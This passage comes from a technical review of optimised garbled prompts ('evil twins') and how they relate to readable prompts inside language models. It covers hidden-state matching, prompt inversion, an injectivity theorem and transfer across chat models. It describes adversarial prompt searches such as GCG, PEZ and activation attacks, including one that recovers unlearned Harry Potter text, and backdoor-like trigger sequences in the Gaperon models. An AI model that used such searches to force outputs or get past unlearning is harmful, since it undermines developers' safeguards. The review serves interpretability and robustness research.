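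The second example has a simpler explanation. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so after "receives" we would expect it to predict something like "a" or "salary", however it has interpreted the earlier text. Most of the decoded sequence keeps the garbled order and only adds "a" several times. Next-token prediction may also explain "He sold". Decoded tokens that form natural phrases are good evidence that the model is using its ordinary knowledge of English, but not that it has rebuilt the original sentence.

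The team also placed an ordinary question after the garbled and readable texts and measured how similar the model's hidden states became as it processed the question. Similarity rose sharply when the model reached words in the question that related to the text. Duan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the question to infer how the keywords are related, and that a garbled text may not be equivalent to its original without a suitable question.

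But in these models, the hidden states for the garbled text cannot change once the question begins, because no position depends on later ones. The similarity can rise only if the comparison includes positions in the question, where both inputs contain the same words, so some increase would occur even if the model extracted no meaning from the garbled text. To establish that the shared words don't explain the whole increase, the researchers would need to put an unrelated text before the same question and show that similarity rises less.

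They also tried to recover grammar from the hidden states of Llama-3-8B. They trained a probe on ordinary English sentences to predict which words depend on which, then applied it to the garbled statement about EcoGardens. Part of the resulting tree links "EcoGardens", "launched", "initiative" and "sust" sensibly, but the researchers show only this tree and selected the sensible part themselves. Such a probe produces a tree for any string, so it would be useful to compare this tree with those it produces for shuffled words.

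This is consistent with the late convergence that Melamed and colleagues found, because a model could process familiar words and phrases in the usual way at their own positions and still combine them differently at the end of the prompt.

### Searching for matching hidden states

All the strings discussed so far came from searches that ignored hidden states. If garbled text always required different internal processing, a search for strings that produce particular hidden states should fail. Akar tested something close to this by searching for suffixes that make a model answer English questions in German.

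Akar searched for suffixes that would produce the same hidden states as a German steering vector at the template tokens before the answer. Akar multiplied the vector by a strength α, which was 2 in the main runs. The table shows how often the resulting suffixes led to German answers on 30 questions, each with its own search.

| Model | Layers matched | German answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10, 14, 18 and 22 of 26 | 86.7% |
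| Qwen3-1.7B | 10, 13, 16 and 20 of 28 | 96.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12, 16, 20 and 24 of 28 | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14, 18, 22 and 28 of 36 | 96.7% |

On Gemma-2-2B, adding the steering vector directly produced German answers to 27 of the 30 questions, and the suffixes produced them for 26. A language detector scored the answers, so the scores measure only whether an answer was in German, not whether its content matched the steered answer.

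The hidden states did not match exactly. When Akar trained one suffix on 20 questions at once, the distance to the target fell quickly and then levelled off after about 100 of the 250 steps. The searches for single questions followed a similar curve. To see how much of the remaining error came from having to use real tokens, Akar replaced the 20 tokens with 20 vectors that could take any value. These soft suffixes got closer to the target than any string of tokens did. They give a rough upper bound on how closely an input can match the target, though a better optimiser might get closer.

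A closer match did not always produce better behaviour, as the next table shows.

| Model and strength | Suffix of tokens | Soft suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, α = 1 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, α = 2 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, α = 1 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, α = 2 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

In the last row, the soft suffixes often made the model return an empty answer. Akar suspects that the vector was too strong and that the soft suffixes drove the hidden states to extreme values. If so, the token strings did better partly because they matched the target less closely.

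Another experiment also showed a mismatch between behaviour and distance. Halfway through the search for a shared suffix for Gemma-2-2B, Akar had GPT-5.5 rewrite the string as fluent text, then continued the search. The final suffix produced German answers to 96.7 per cent of new questions, compared with 73.3 per cent without the rewriting, but its hidden states ended up about as far from the target as before. The total distance evidently leaves out something that affects the behaviour.

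Akar also ran the comparison in reverse, measuring how the suffix changed the hidden states at the template tokens for each question and then adding that change to the model without the suffix. This produced German answers to only 50 per cent of the questions at the original strength and 63.3 per cent at double strength. Adding the average change over all 30 questions worked better, producing German answers to 66.7 and 80 per cent respectively. The hidden states at these positions therefore carry a good part of the suffix's effect, but perhaps not all of it. While writing the answer, the model can also draw directly on the suffix tokens, which are missing when only the change is added. Adding a change at four layers in a row may also overshoot, because each addition carries forward to the next layer.

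These results show that optimised text can bring chosen hidden states close enough to a target to reproduce a simple behaviour. Unusual text therefore need not be processed differently from ordinary text, and some of the divergence in evil-twin pairs may exist only because the search did not penalise it. The experiment would be a more direct test if the target came from a readable instruction, such as "Please answer in German", instead of a steering vector.

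### Swapping hidden states within a pair

A more decisive test would be activation patching, in which researchers run the model on one input, replace some of its internal values with those from another, and measure the effect on the output. Here they would swap hidden states between a readable prompt and its garbled version and check whether the output stays the same.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used patching on a related problem. They studied the Gaperon models, whose developers had trained them to switch from English to French or German after certain meaningless sequences of three Latin words. To find the attention heads (separate parts of a layer's attention mechanism) responsible for the switch, they ran the model with a fake trigger x̃ and inserted each head's average output a from runs with the real trigger. The effect on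 the first token y of the French or German continuation is

Δ = log P(y | x̃, with a inserted) − log P(y | x̃).

They then looked for the heads that matter when the preceding text really is in French or German. Of the ten most important heads in each case, three to six were the same, depending on the model and language. Chance would give almost no overlap. A meaningless string can thus act partly through heads that also process ordinary language. However, the models learned these triggers in training, and a string found by search might work differently.

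For an evil-twin pair, the design needs a control, because the two outputs are already nearly equal and a swap that had no effect would look like a success. The experimenter would use three prompts: the readable request x, its garbled version x′ and an unrelated request z. In a chat model, the template tokens after each prompt provide matching positions. The experimenter would run the model on x′, replace the hidden states at those positions after one layer with the ones from x, and measure how far the output moves from the usual answers to x. Repeating this with the hidden states from z would show whether those positions affect the output at that layer. In the earliest layers they probably would not, since they hold little information about the prompt yet.

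The test is informative at layers where swapping in hidden states from z changes the answer. If swapping in hidden states from x at those layers leaves the answer unchanged, the rest of the model treats the two versions as interchangeable, even if a classifier can tell them apart. If it disrupts the answer, and swaps between readable paraphrases do not, the model is processing the garbled prompt differently at that stage. The late convergence in the logit-lens results suggests that swaps might be harmless only in the last few layers, but those results cannot distinguish different processing from a different way of storing the same information.

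## Whether two different prompts are ever identical inside a model

A readable prompt and its garbled version almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that the map from prompts to last-token hidden states is almost surely injective, meaning that no two different prompts give the same state.

Let r(s; θ) be the last layer's hidden state at the last token of prompt s, where θ stands for all the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After T steps of training, with probability one,

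s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The probability is over the random parameters a model starts with, not over prompts. The theorem therefore predicts that a trained model has no colliding pairs at all, rather than a few rare ones.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The model is a transformer in which each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
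- Its components are real-analytic functions, which means that near every point each one equals a convergent power series.
- Its starting parameters come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Polynomials, exponentials and the smooth activation functions that current models use in their feed-forward blocks are all real-analytic. The researchers checked 18 well-known models and found that all of them are real-analytic. ReLU, an older activation function, is not, because it has a kink at zero.

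### Why collisions have probability zero

A toy model shows the idea. Suppose that there are two tokens, A and B, whose embeddings are the single numbers a and b. The hidden state at the second position is the current token's embedding plus w times the previous token's. The prompt "A B" then gives b + wa, and "B A" gives a + wb. The squared distance between them is

(b + wa − a − wb)² = (b − a)²(1 − w)².

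The prompts collide only if a = b or w = 1. Each condition describes a plane in the three-dimensional space of possible values of a, b and w. A plane has no volume, so parameters drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy either condition with probability zero.

The full proof uses the same argument. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the parameters, because combining real-analytic functions gives another one. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning one with no volume. A single parameter setting that gives the two prompts different hidden states rules out the first case. In the toy model, a = 0, b = 1 and w = 0 is one such setting.

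For a transformer, the researchers construct such a setting by hand. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off everything except the embeddings of the last token and its position, and choose values for these that distinguish the two prompts. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first difference and copies the token from that position. The resulting model would be useless as a language model, but the proof only requires that such a setting exists.

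This covers one pair of prompts. There are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so there are finitely many pairs, and combining finitely many sets of zero volume gives a set of zero volume.

Training could make collisions likely only if an update flattened a region with volume onto a set with zero volume. Suppose the loss in the toy model is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at the collision, w = 1. A gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from 1 by 1 − η, so a step of size 1 lands exactly on the collision from any starting point, but a smaller step leaves a gap. In general, an update turns θ into θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss. The determinant of the update's derivative measures how much it stretches or shrinks small regions. This determinant is also real-analytic, and it is positive when all the parameters are zero, so it can vanish only on a set with zero volume. The parameters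 therefore still have a continuous distribution after each step and avoid collisions with probability one.

The toy model also shows how weak the theorem's guarantee is. With η = 0.5, the gap halves at every step, and after 50 steps it is less than 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size. The prompts still don't collide, but no practical measurement could tell them apart.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to output distributions. Its proof differs from the original only in the hand-made setting, where the two hidden states must also lead to different next-token probabilities. Under the same assumptions, the KL divergence between the output distributions for two different prompts is almost surely above zero.

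### Exceptions

Giving two tokens exactly the same embedding creates collisions, because prompts that differ only in those tokens then have the same hidden states. Giving two positions the same embedding can have a similar effect if the other parameters hide the order of the tokens.

Ordinary training can also fall outside the theorem's assumptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) restates the theorem layer by layer and argues that it also holds for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. But the argument does not cover clipping large gradients, forcing parameters into a permitted range, or updating them in low-precision arithmetic. Developers of large models commonly use clipping and low precision, so the theorem describes an idealised version of their training. The proof therefore can't rule out collisions in these models, though this doesn't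 make them likely.

Computers also store hidden states with limited precision. A hidden state in Mistral-7B is 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow 2^65,536 different states. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 2^65,536 possible prompts of 4,400 tokens, so some of them must share a hidden state. The theorem doesn't apply to these pairs because it concerns exact real numbers, but nobody could hope to find them by sampling.

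### Looking for collisions

The paper that proved the theorem also tested trained models for collisions. It sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, the Pile and Python code, and compared the last-token hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons per model. The threshold for a collision was a distance of 10⁻⁶, and no pair came close to it. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts' hidden states.

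| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit weights) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The researchers take the growth in separation with depth as a sign that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts. But hidden-state vectors also get longer in deeper layers, which increases all distances. When von Strauss corrected for vector length in Llama 3 and Qwen models, separation stayed roughly constant across layers.

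Random sampling could easily miss a rare collision, so the researchers took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives more than 34 billion pairs per prompt, or 343 billion in all. They found no collisions in Gemma 3 1B or GPT-2 Small. But these pairs differ in their last token, which affects the last hidden state most directly, while a difference early in a long prompt has more opportunity to fade. Von Strauss found that, as prompts got longer, the hardest pairs to separate moved closer together relative to the number of tokens in which they differed.

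Quantising the weights, which means storing them in fewer bits to save memory, produced no collisions at 8 or 4 bits. The researchers write that it more than doubled the smallest distances, but by their own figures 4-bit weights increased them only about 1.8 times for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.5 times for Mistral-7B. Von Strauss instead quantised the activations, the values computed as the model runs, and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. This difference makes sense because coarse weights change what the model computes but still allow finely spaced hidden states, while coarsely rounding the hidden states makes nearby vectors identical.

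### Prompts with the same next token

An appendix to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* tests something closer to functional equivalence, using different prompts that lead to the same next token. Some of these prompts list English words with their French translations, or sums with their answers, and end with a new item to complete. Within each set, the prompts differ only in the separator between question and answer, which is an arrow, a colon, an equals sign or a hyphen. In Mistral-7B, the smallest last-layer distance between prompts was 2.3 for the translations and 4.4 for the sums. The test is weak because each prompt ends in its separator, so the last tokens differ.

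The other set of prompts avoids this problem. Each begins with a different 50-token passage from Wikipedia and ends with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The model always predicts "dog". Across 10,000 such prompts, the smallest distance in Mistral-7B was 0.012 after the first layer, where the last position has taken in little information from the passage. After the last layer it was 3.5, so the hidden state still contained information about the passage, even though the passage didn't change the model's top prediction.

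By comparison, the closest pairs among the 100,000 ordinary prompts were nearly identical pieces of Python code, typically differing only in the number of line breaks at the end. One such pair was 1.1 apart in Mistral-7B. Prompts with the same predicted token can thus be further apart than two near-copies of a file. However, the researchers matched only the most likely token, so the test doesn't show how far apart hidden states can be when the whole output distributions are close.

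### Recovering the prompt from hidden states

If every prompt has its own hidden state, the hidden state determines the prompt. The researchers used this to build SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly from the hidden states at all its positions in one layer. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials, although there are about 10^94 possible prompts. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, which shortens the search further.

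SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small, including ten strings of random tokens, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. In another test, with 100-token prompts, it recovered random strings as reliably as ordinary text, so the hidden states preserve both equally well.

The algorithm needs the hidden state at every position because each one lets it confirm one more token. With only the last hidden state, it would have to guess the whole prompt before it could check anything. The theorem guarantees that the answer is unique but provides no quick way to find it. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, a network trained to reconstruct text from GPT-2 Small's hidden states exactly recovered 94 per cent of 32-token texts when given the states at all positions. A similar network given a single hidden state recovered no text exactly and only 7.8 per cent of the tokens.

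*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) found even less with 512-token texts. Badger trained small language models to predict the next token, then trained decoders to reconstruct the text from the last hidden state. The decoder got 5.0 per cent of the tokens right for a trained transformer and 4.7 per cent for an untrained one. Badger therefore distinguishes between models that give every input in a finite set its own hidden state, as practically all do, and models whose inputs can be recovered with a reasonable amount of computing.

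### A gradient search that recovered nothing

The researchers compared SIPIT with PEZ, the method from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that adjusts all of a prompt's tokens together. They changed its loss to the distance between hidden states and allowed it about 250,000 steps for a 20-token prompt. PEZ took an average of 6,133 seconds per prompt, and its accuracy was zero.

This failure shows how hard it is to search over whole prompts, since an exact solution existed and PEZ didn't find it. SIPIT also uses gradients, so the failure doesn't show that gradients are useless. The score counts only matching tokens, so the prompts PEZ found may still have been good substitutes, since a string can have a similar effect without sharing any token with the original. PEZ also used SIPIT's step sizes and stopping rules, and might have done better with settings of its own.

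Gradient descent works much better one position at a time. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, started from an arbitrary vector at each position of a GPT-2 Small prompt and adjusted it until the hidden state came close to the target. They then looked up the nearest tokens, ran the model on each in turn, and kept the first that reproduced the target. With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly. Raising the limits to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates increased this to 97.5 per cent.

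Most of the errors were near misses on very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a slightly inaccurate vector can end up nearer to the wrong one. A wrong token then prevents a match at every later position. SIPIT recovered all of the same 100 prompts in full, and was 27 to 47 times faster because it tests real tokens throughout the search.

Melamed and colleagues found evil twins by minimising a loss. Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited samples, only the original prompt reaches the lowest possible value of that loss. In their experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct continued sequences of numbers under an instruction to love a particular animal, and they used GCG to search for a prompt that would make those continuations likely. The search closed nearly half the gap in loss between an empty prompt and the original instruction, but in 20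 attempts it never found a prompt that named the animal. With GCG's strings as prompts, the model chose that animal as its favourite only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent under the original instruction.

### How different hidden states give similar outputs

Different hidden states can produce nearly the same output distribution, so the theorem does not rule out functional equivalence between prompts. Every useful claim of invariance about these models is approximate, because exact matches almost never occur.

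A simple rule relates a small change in the hidden state to its effect on the output. Let p_y be the probability of next token y at hidden state h, and q_y its probability at h + δ. The KL divergence between the two distributions is Σ_y p_y (ln p_y − ln q_y). For small δ,

ln q_y ≈ ln p_y + g_yᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_yδ,

where g_y is the gradient of ln p_y with respect to h, and H_y is the matrix of its second derivatives. Substituting this gives

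KL ≈ −(Σ_y p_y g_y)ᵀδ − ½ δᵀ(Σ_y p_y H_y)δ.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their first and second derivatives add up to zero. The vector p_y g_y is the gradient of p_y, so the first sum vanishes. The matrix p_y H_y equals the second derivatives of p_y minus p_y g_y g_yᵀ, so the second sum reduces to −Σ_y p_y g_y g_yᵀ. What remains is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Σ_y p_y g_y g_yᵀ.

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of hidden states, and each eigenvalue λ measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that direction. A step of length c along an eigenvector changes the output by about ½λc² nats.

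Take the earlier example of a hidden state (a, b) and two possible next tokens, but let b have a slight effect: the score for "yes" is now a + 0.01b, and the score for "no" is still 0. At (0, 0), both tokens have a probability of 0.5. The gradients are (0.5, 0.005) for "yes" and (−0.5, −0.005) for "no", so

F = [0.25, 0.0025; 0.0025, 0.000025],

with a semicolon between the rows. The sensitive direction is (1, 0.01), with an eigenvalue of about 0.25. The ignored direction is (−0.01, 1), with an eigenvalue of zero. The table shows what happens when the hidden state moves away from (0, 0).

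| Change in (a, b) | Distance moved | KL from the rule | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| (0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| (−0.4, 40) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

In the third row, the hidden state moves a hundred times as far as in the first, but the output doesn't change. The distance between two hidden states is therefore a poor guide to functional equivalence unless we also know the direction. By the result of Hu and colleagues, two prompts in a real model almost surely never differ by a step with exactly zero effect, but the effect can be close to zero. The rule's main limit, shown in the last row, is that it becomes inaccurate when the output changes a lot.

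### Removing the sensitive directions

The same rule works at an earlier layer if the gradients include the effect of all later layers. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* applies it at the middle layer of several models. The researcher ran each model on short texts, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the last token's hidden state, and used these gradients to estimate an average F. The researcher took the 128 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the sensitive directions, then either removed the part of the hidden state in those directions or kept only that part, and ran the remaining layers as usual. The table gives the median KL divergence from the normal output, in nats.

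| Model | Dimensions | Texts used to estimate F | Sensitive part removed | Only sensitive part kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2,000 | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 2,000 | 0.006 | 3.05 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 2,000 | 0.023 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 200 | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 200 | 0.201 | 10.54 |

The small numbers for the newer models are surprising, because removing the sensitive part changes the hidden state only in the directions where F is largest, which by the rule should have a large effect on the output. GPT-2 Small behaves roughly as expected, but Mistral-7B's predictions hardly change. The paper's explanation is that the removal is too large a change for a local rule, and that the later layers can recover nearly the usual output from the altered hidden state. The large numbers in the last column are less surprising, since keeping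 only 128 of Mistral-7B's 4,096 dimensions discards 97 per cent of them.

A simpler explanation for the largest models is that the 128 directions may not have been the sensitive ones. The researcher estimated F for these models from only 200 texts, then checked the estimate by comparing two separate sets of 200. Within each set, the top 128 directions accounted for about 99 per cent of the total squared size of the gradients. But the first set's directions accounted for only 6.7 per cent of the second set's total in Mistral-7B, 5.3 per cent in Qwen3-14B and 6.2 per cent in a DeepSeek model of similar size. In Mistral-7B, 128 random directions out of 4,096 would account for about 3 per cent on average. The experiment may therefore have removed directions that were only slightly more sensitive on new text than random ones, and removing 128 random directions could well do little harm.

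The results for TinyLlama and Phi-2 are harder to explain this way, because their estimates come from 2,000 texts. That is still fewer than the number of dimensions in either model, and the paper recommends using far more texts than dimensions to identify the directions reliably. The check with two separate sets covered only the three largest models, so it is unclear whether the smaller models really tolerate losing their most sensitive directions.

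## Whether the equivalence comes from the model or from the search

A garbled prompt can share a continuation with a readable one simply because there are far more prompts than continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ possible ten-token prompts but only 50,000⁸ possible eight-token continuations. Any rule that assigns one continuation to each prompt, even at random, therefore gives each continuation an average of 50,000², or 2.5 billion, prompts. Hardly any of these prompts are sentences, so the existence of a garbled equivalent is, by itself, very weak evidence that a model has learned anything.

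The lottery assumes that every continuation is equally likely and that each prompt's continuation is independent of the others. Trained models violate the first assumption because they mostly write fluent text. The table shows how many ten-token prompts there would be for each possible continuation if only 50 of the 50,000 tokens were plausible at each step.

| Length of continuation | All 50,000 tokens possible | 50 tokens possible |
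|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 2.5 × 10³³ |
| 20 tokens | 10⁻⁴⁷ | 10¹³ |

A fluent continuation would have far more garbled equivalents than the simple count suggests. Under the lottery, a 20-token continuation would almost certainly have no ten-token prompt, but a fluent one could have trillions. A meaningless continuation might have none.

Models also violate the second assumption, since similar prompts tend to have related continuations. In a lottery, swapping one token would produce an unrelated continuation, so a search could not approach its target gradually. Each attempt at an eight-token target would have about a 1 in 4 × 10³⁷ chance of success, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues tested at most 12,800 candidates per string. The success of such searches shows that the models respond to small changes in an orderly way, which gradients can exploit.

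The count also applies only to the most likely continuation. An evil twin has to make a whole range of long answers probable, and there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. Chance would practically never produce such a match among ten-token prompts, so it can't explain the close output distributions.

### Easy and difficult targets

A search's success depends heavily on the target text. This matters because if a search could force any output from a model, its success would be little evidence about that model. With 20-token prompts, Cherepanova and Zou made Vicuna-7B reproduce 91 per cent of targets of up to ten tokens, but fewer than 20 per cent of those longer than 22 tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the figures were 71 per cent and fewer than 10 per cent.

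The search's success also depended on the kind of text. For Vicuna-7B, it succeeded on 81 per cent of toxic sentences, 66 per cent of Wikipedia sentences, 40 per cent of news headlines and 35 per cent of email sentences. The order was much the same in the three other models. The easier collections had lower average perplexity, meaning that the models already gave their texts higher probability. Four collections are too few to establish a cause, and the researchers found no clear trend among individual targets. But when they used random tokens as targets, the success rate fell below 3 per cent. Under the lottery explanation, random and fluent targets would be equally easy, so the search's success depends on what the model already tends to write.

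Cherepanova and Zou also compared their garbled prompts with the readable request "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. On Wikipedia sentences, the Llama model's average loss was 0.60 nats per token with garbled prompts and 1.9 with the request, or typical token probabilities of 55 and 15 per cent. For Vicuna-7B, the request did better, with a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.26 for garbled prompts. Garbled prompts therefore do not always work better than plain English. The Llama model may also have tended to introduce the sentence with a polite remark, which would make the request look worse than it was.

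Most of the successful prompts were fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70 per cent of them (more than 80 per cent, according to the paper's introduction), and removing all the punctuation broke 97 per cent. This is consistent with the finding that pruning can shorten most garbled strings. If 70 per cent of single deletions break a 20-token string, six are still harmless, and pruning searches for those. The fragility may come partly from the search, because the loss measures only how well the exact string works, not whether it survives edits.

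### How much input controls how much output

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of the input a search must control to fix a given amount of output. Fort took a context of random tokens and used gradient descent to change the embeddings of the first few, aiming for a continuation of random tokens. The achievable length grew in proportion to the number of embeddings changed:

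t_max = κa.

Here a is the number of embeddings, κ is a constant for each model, and t_max is the target length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent. Fort defines success as the share of target tokens that the model predicts correctly, so about half the tokens are wrong at t_max. By this lenient measure, one embedding could control about 24 tokens in Pythia-70M and 128 in Pythia-1.4B.

An extended version, Fort (2025), *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, gives an example with the context "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the embedding of "A" makes the model continue with "turtle", and changing all 1,024 makes it output a 40-token passage from a war poem.

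Fort's explanation resembles the counting argument but uses bits. An embedding in Pythia-70M consists of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Choosing one token from the vocabulary takes about 15.6 bits, so 24.2 output tokens take about 378 bits. The search therefore needs about 22 bits of input for each bit of output. This ratio was between 15 and 25 for all the Pythia models, although the largest has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. This suggests the amount of control depends mainly on how many numbers the search can adjust.

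But the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Phi-1, a Microsoft model trained mainly on code, has embeddings of the same length as Pythia-1.4B, yet the search needed 49 bits of input per bit of output on Phi-1 and only 16 on Pythia-1.4B. This difference may come from the models' training data.

Real tokens give much less control. On Pythia-70M, Fort needed about 12 tokens to force one random output token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four. If prompts were matched to outputs at random, roughly one input token per output token would be enough. Part of the gap comes from the search, which chose one token at a time and never revised earlier choices. Rakotonirina and colleagues needed only ten tokens to produce fluent continuations that averaged about eight tokens. They used a larger model and a different search, so the comparison is loose, but again fluent text was much easier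 to produce than random text.

### What happens without training

The most direct way to separate the model from the search is to run the same search on an untrained network. In a footnote, Kervadec and colleagues report doing this for their factual tasks. They ran their searches with the same settings on OPT-1.3b with three different sets of random parameters. The garbled prompts had an accuracy of zero in nearly all cases, compared with an average of 46.1 per cent in the trained model. Soft prompts averaged 58.0 per cent in the trained model, but at best they made the untrained networks give a task's most common answer every time.

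The averages for the trained model leave out tasks on which one kind of prompt never exceeded 10 per cent, but the contrast is still large. The search clearly can't create the ability to answer these questions, which is unsurprising because an untrained network contains no facts. A single prompt has to produce the right continent for hundreds of places, and nothing in random parameters links places to continents.

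The test therefore shows that garbled prompts retrieve facts only if the model is trained, but not whether two prompts can have similar outputs without training. An untrained network may spread its probability fairly evenly over the vocabulary whatever the prompt. In that case, even unrelated prompts could have a small KL divergence between them, and a search for evil twins would succeed trivially.

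A comparison by Cherepanova and Zou avoids this problem. They ran the search on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and on a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The search made the original model write 66 per cent of 60 sentences about the books, but made the fine-tuned model write only 36 per cent. The architecture and the search were the same, so the drop must come from the change in parameters. The sentences were also less probable under the fine-tuned model, which fits the pattern that improbable text is harder to produce.

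The tokens in the garbled prompts also reflect the model's training. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "Wikipedia" or "wiki", and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The Wikipedia terms never appear in the target sentences. The search seems to have used an association between these terms and a style of writing, which the model could only have learned from text.

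### Transfer to chat models

A string that works only because of accidents in one model's parameters should fail on other models. Melamed and colleagues tested this with 100 strings optimised on Vicuna-7B, starting from GPT-4's readable guesses. They gave the strings to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B itself, and had GPT-4 rate the responses. A rating of 3 means the response faithfully answers the original request, 2 means it captures the general idea, and 1 means it doesn't answer the request at all. The table shows the number of responses with each rating. Some rows add up to 99.

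| Model | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 71 | 24 | 5 |
| Mistral Small | 67 | 12 | 21 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 64 | 28 | 7 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 64 | 27 | 8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 64 | 27 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Mistral Medium | 54 | 30 | 16 |
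| Mistral Tiny | 53 | 22 | 24 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 53 | 19 | 28 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Every model except Claude 3 Haiku gave a faithful answer to more than half of the strings. Gemini Pro did so slightly more often than Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search, so the strings can't depend entirely on accidents in Vicuna's parameters. But complete failures were much more common on several models, from 31 on GPT-4 to 59 on Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 7 on Vicuna-7B. Some of these may be replies in which a cautious chat model asked what the user meant. The Llama 2 chat models had few failures, but they are closely related to Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned from a Llama 2 base model.

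The ratings use a looser standard than the search did, because Gemini Pro can answer a garbled string faithfully even if its output distributions for that string and the original request differ. The table also lacks ratings for responses to the original requests, to paraphrases, or to a few keywords from each string. Without them, we can't tell how much of the success requires the optimised string.

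Duan and colleagues included a more useful baseline. They tested five models not used in their search on the garbled statements about invented facts and the garbled arithmetic problems, and compared the results with those for readable and shuffled versions.

| Model | Facts: readable | Facts: garbled | Facts: shuffled | Arithmetic: readable | Arithmetic: garbled | Arithmetic: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
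| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

On every model and both tests, the garbled text did better than the shuffled words. In arithmetic, the new models did better on average than the two used in the search (0.54 against 0.31), probably because most of them are more capable. These results fit better with a general ability to make sense of damaged text, which improves as models do, than with strings that exploit peculiarities of the original models. The search also favoured strings that transfer, because each one had to work on both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

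### Small and large models

Melamed and colleagues also tested how well strings found for 100 HellaSwag sentences transfer between Pythia models of different sizes. They measured transfer by dividing a string's KL divergence on the new model by its divergence on the model used in the search. They concluded that strings transfer very well from large models to small ones, but less well in the other direction.

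This makes transfer to small models look better than it is, because divergences are generally lower on them. When run directly on each model, the search reached an average divergence of 13.3 nats on the 70-million-parameter model and 19.7 on the 6.9-billion-parameter one. It is fairer to divide a transferred string's divergence by the divergence the search achieves directly on the new model. The table shows both ratios, calculated from the paper's averages.

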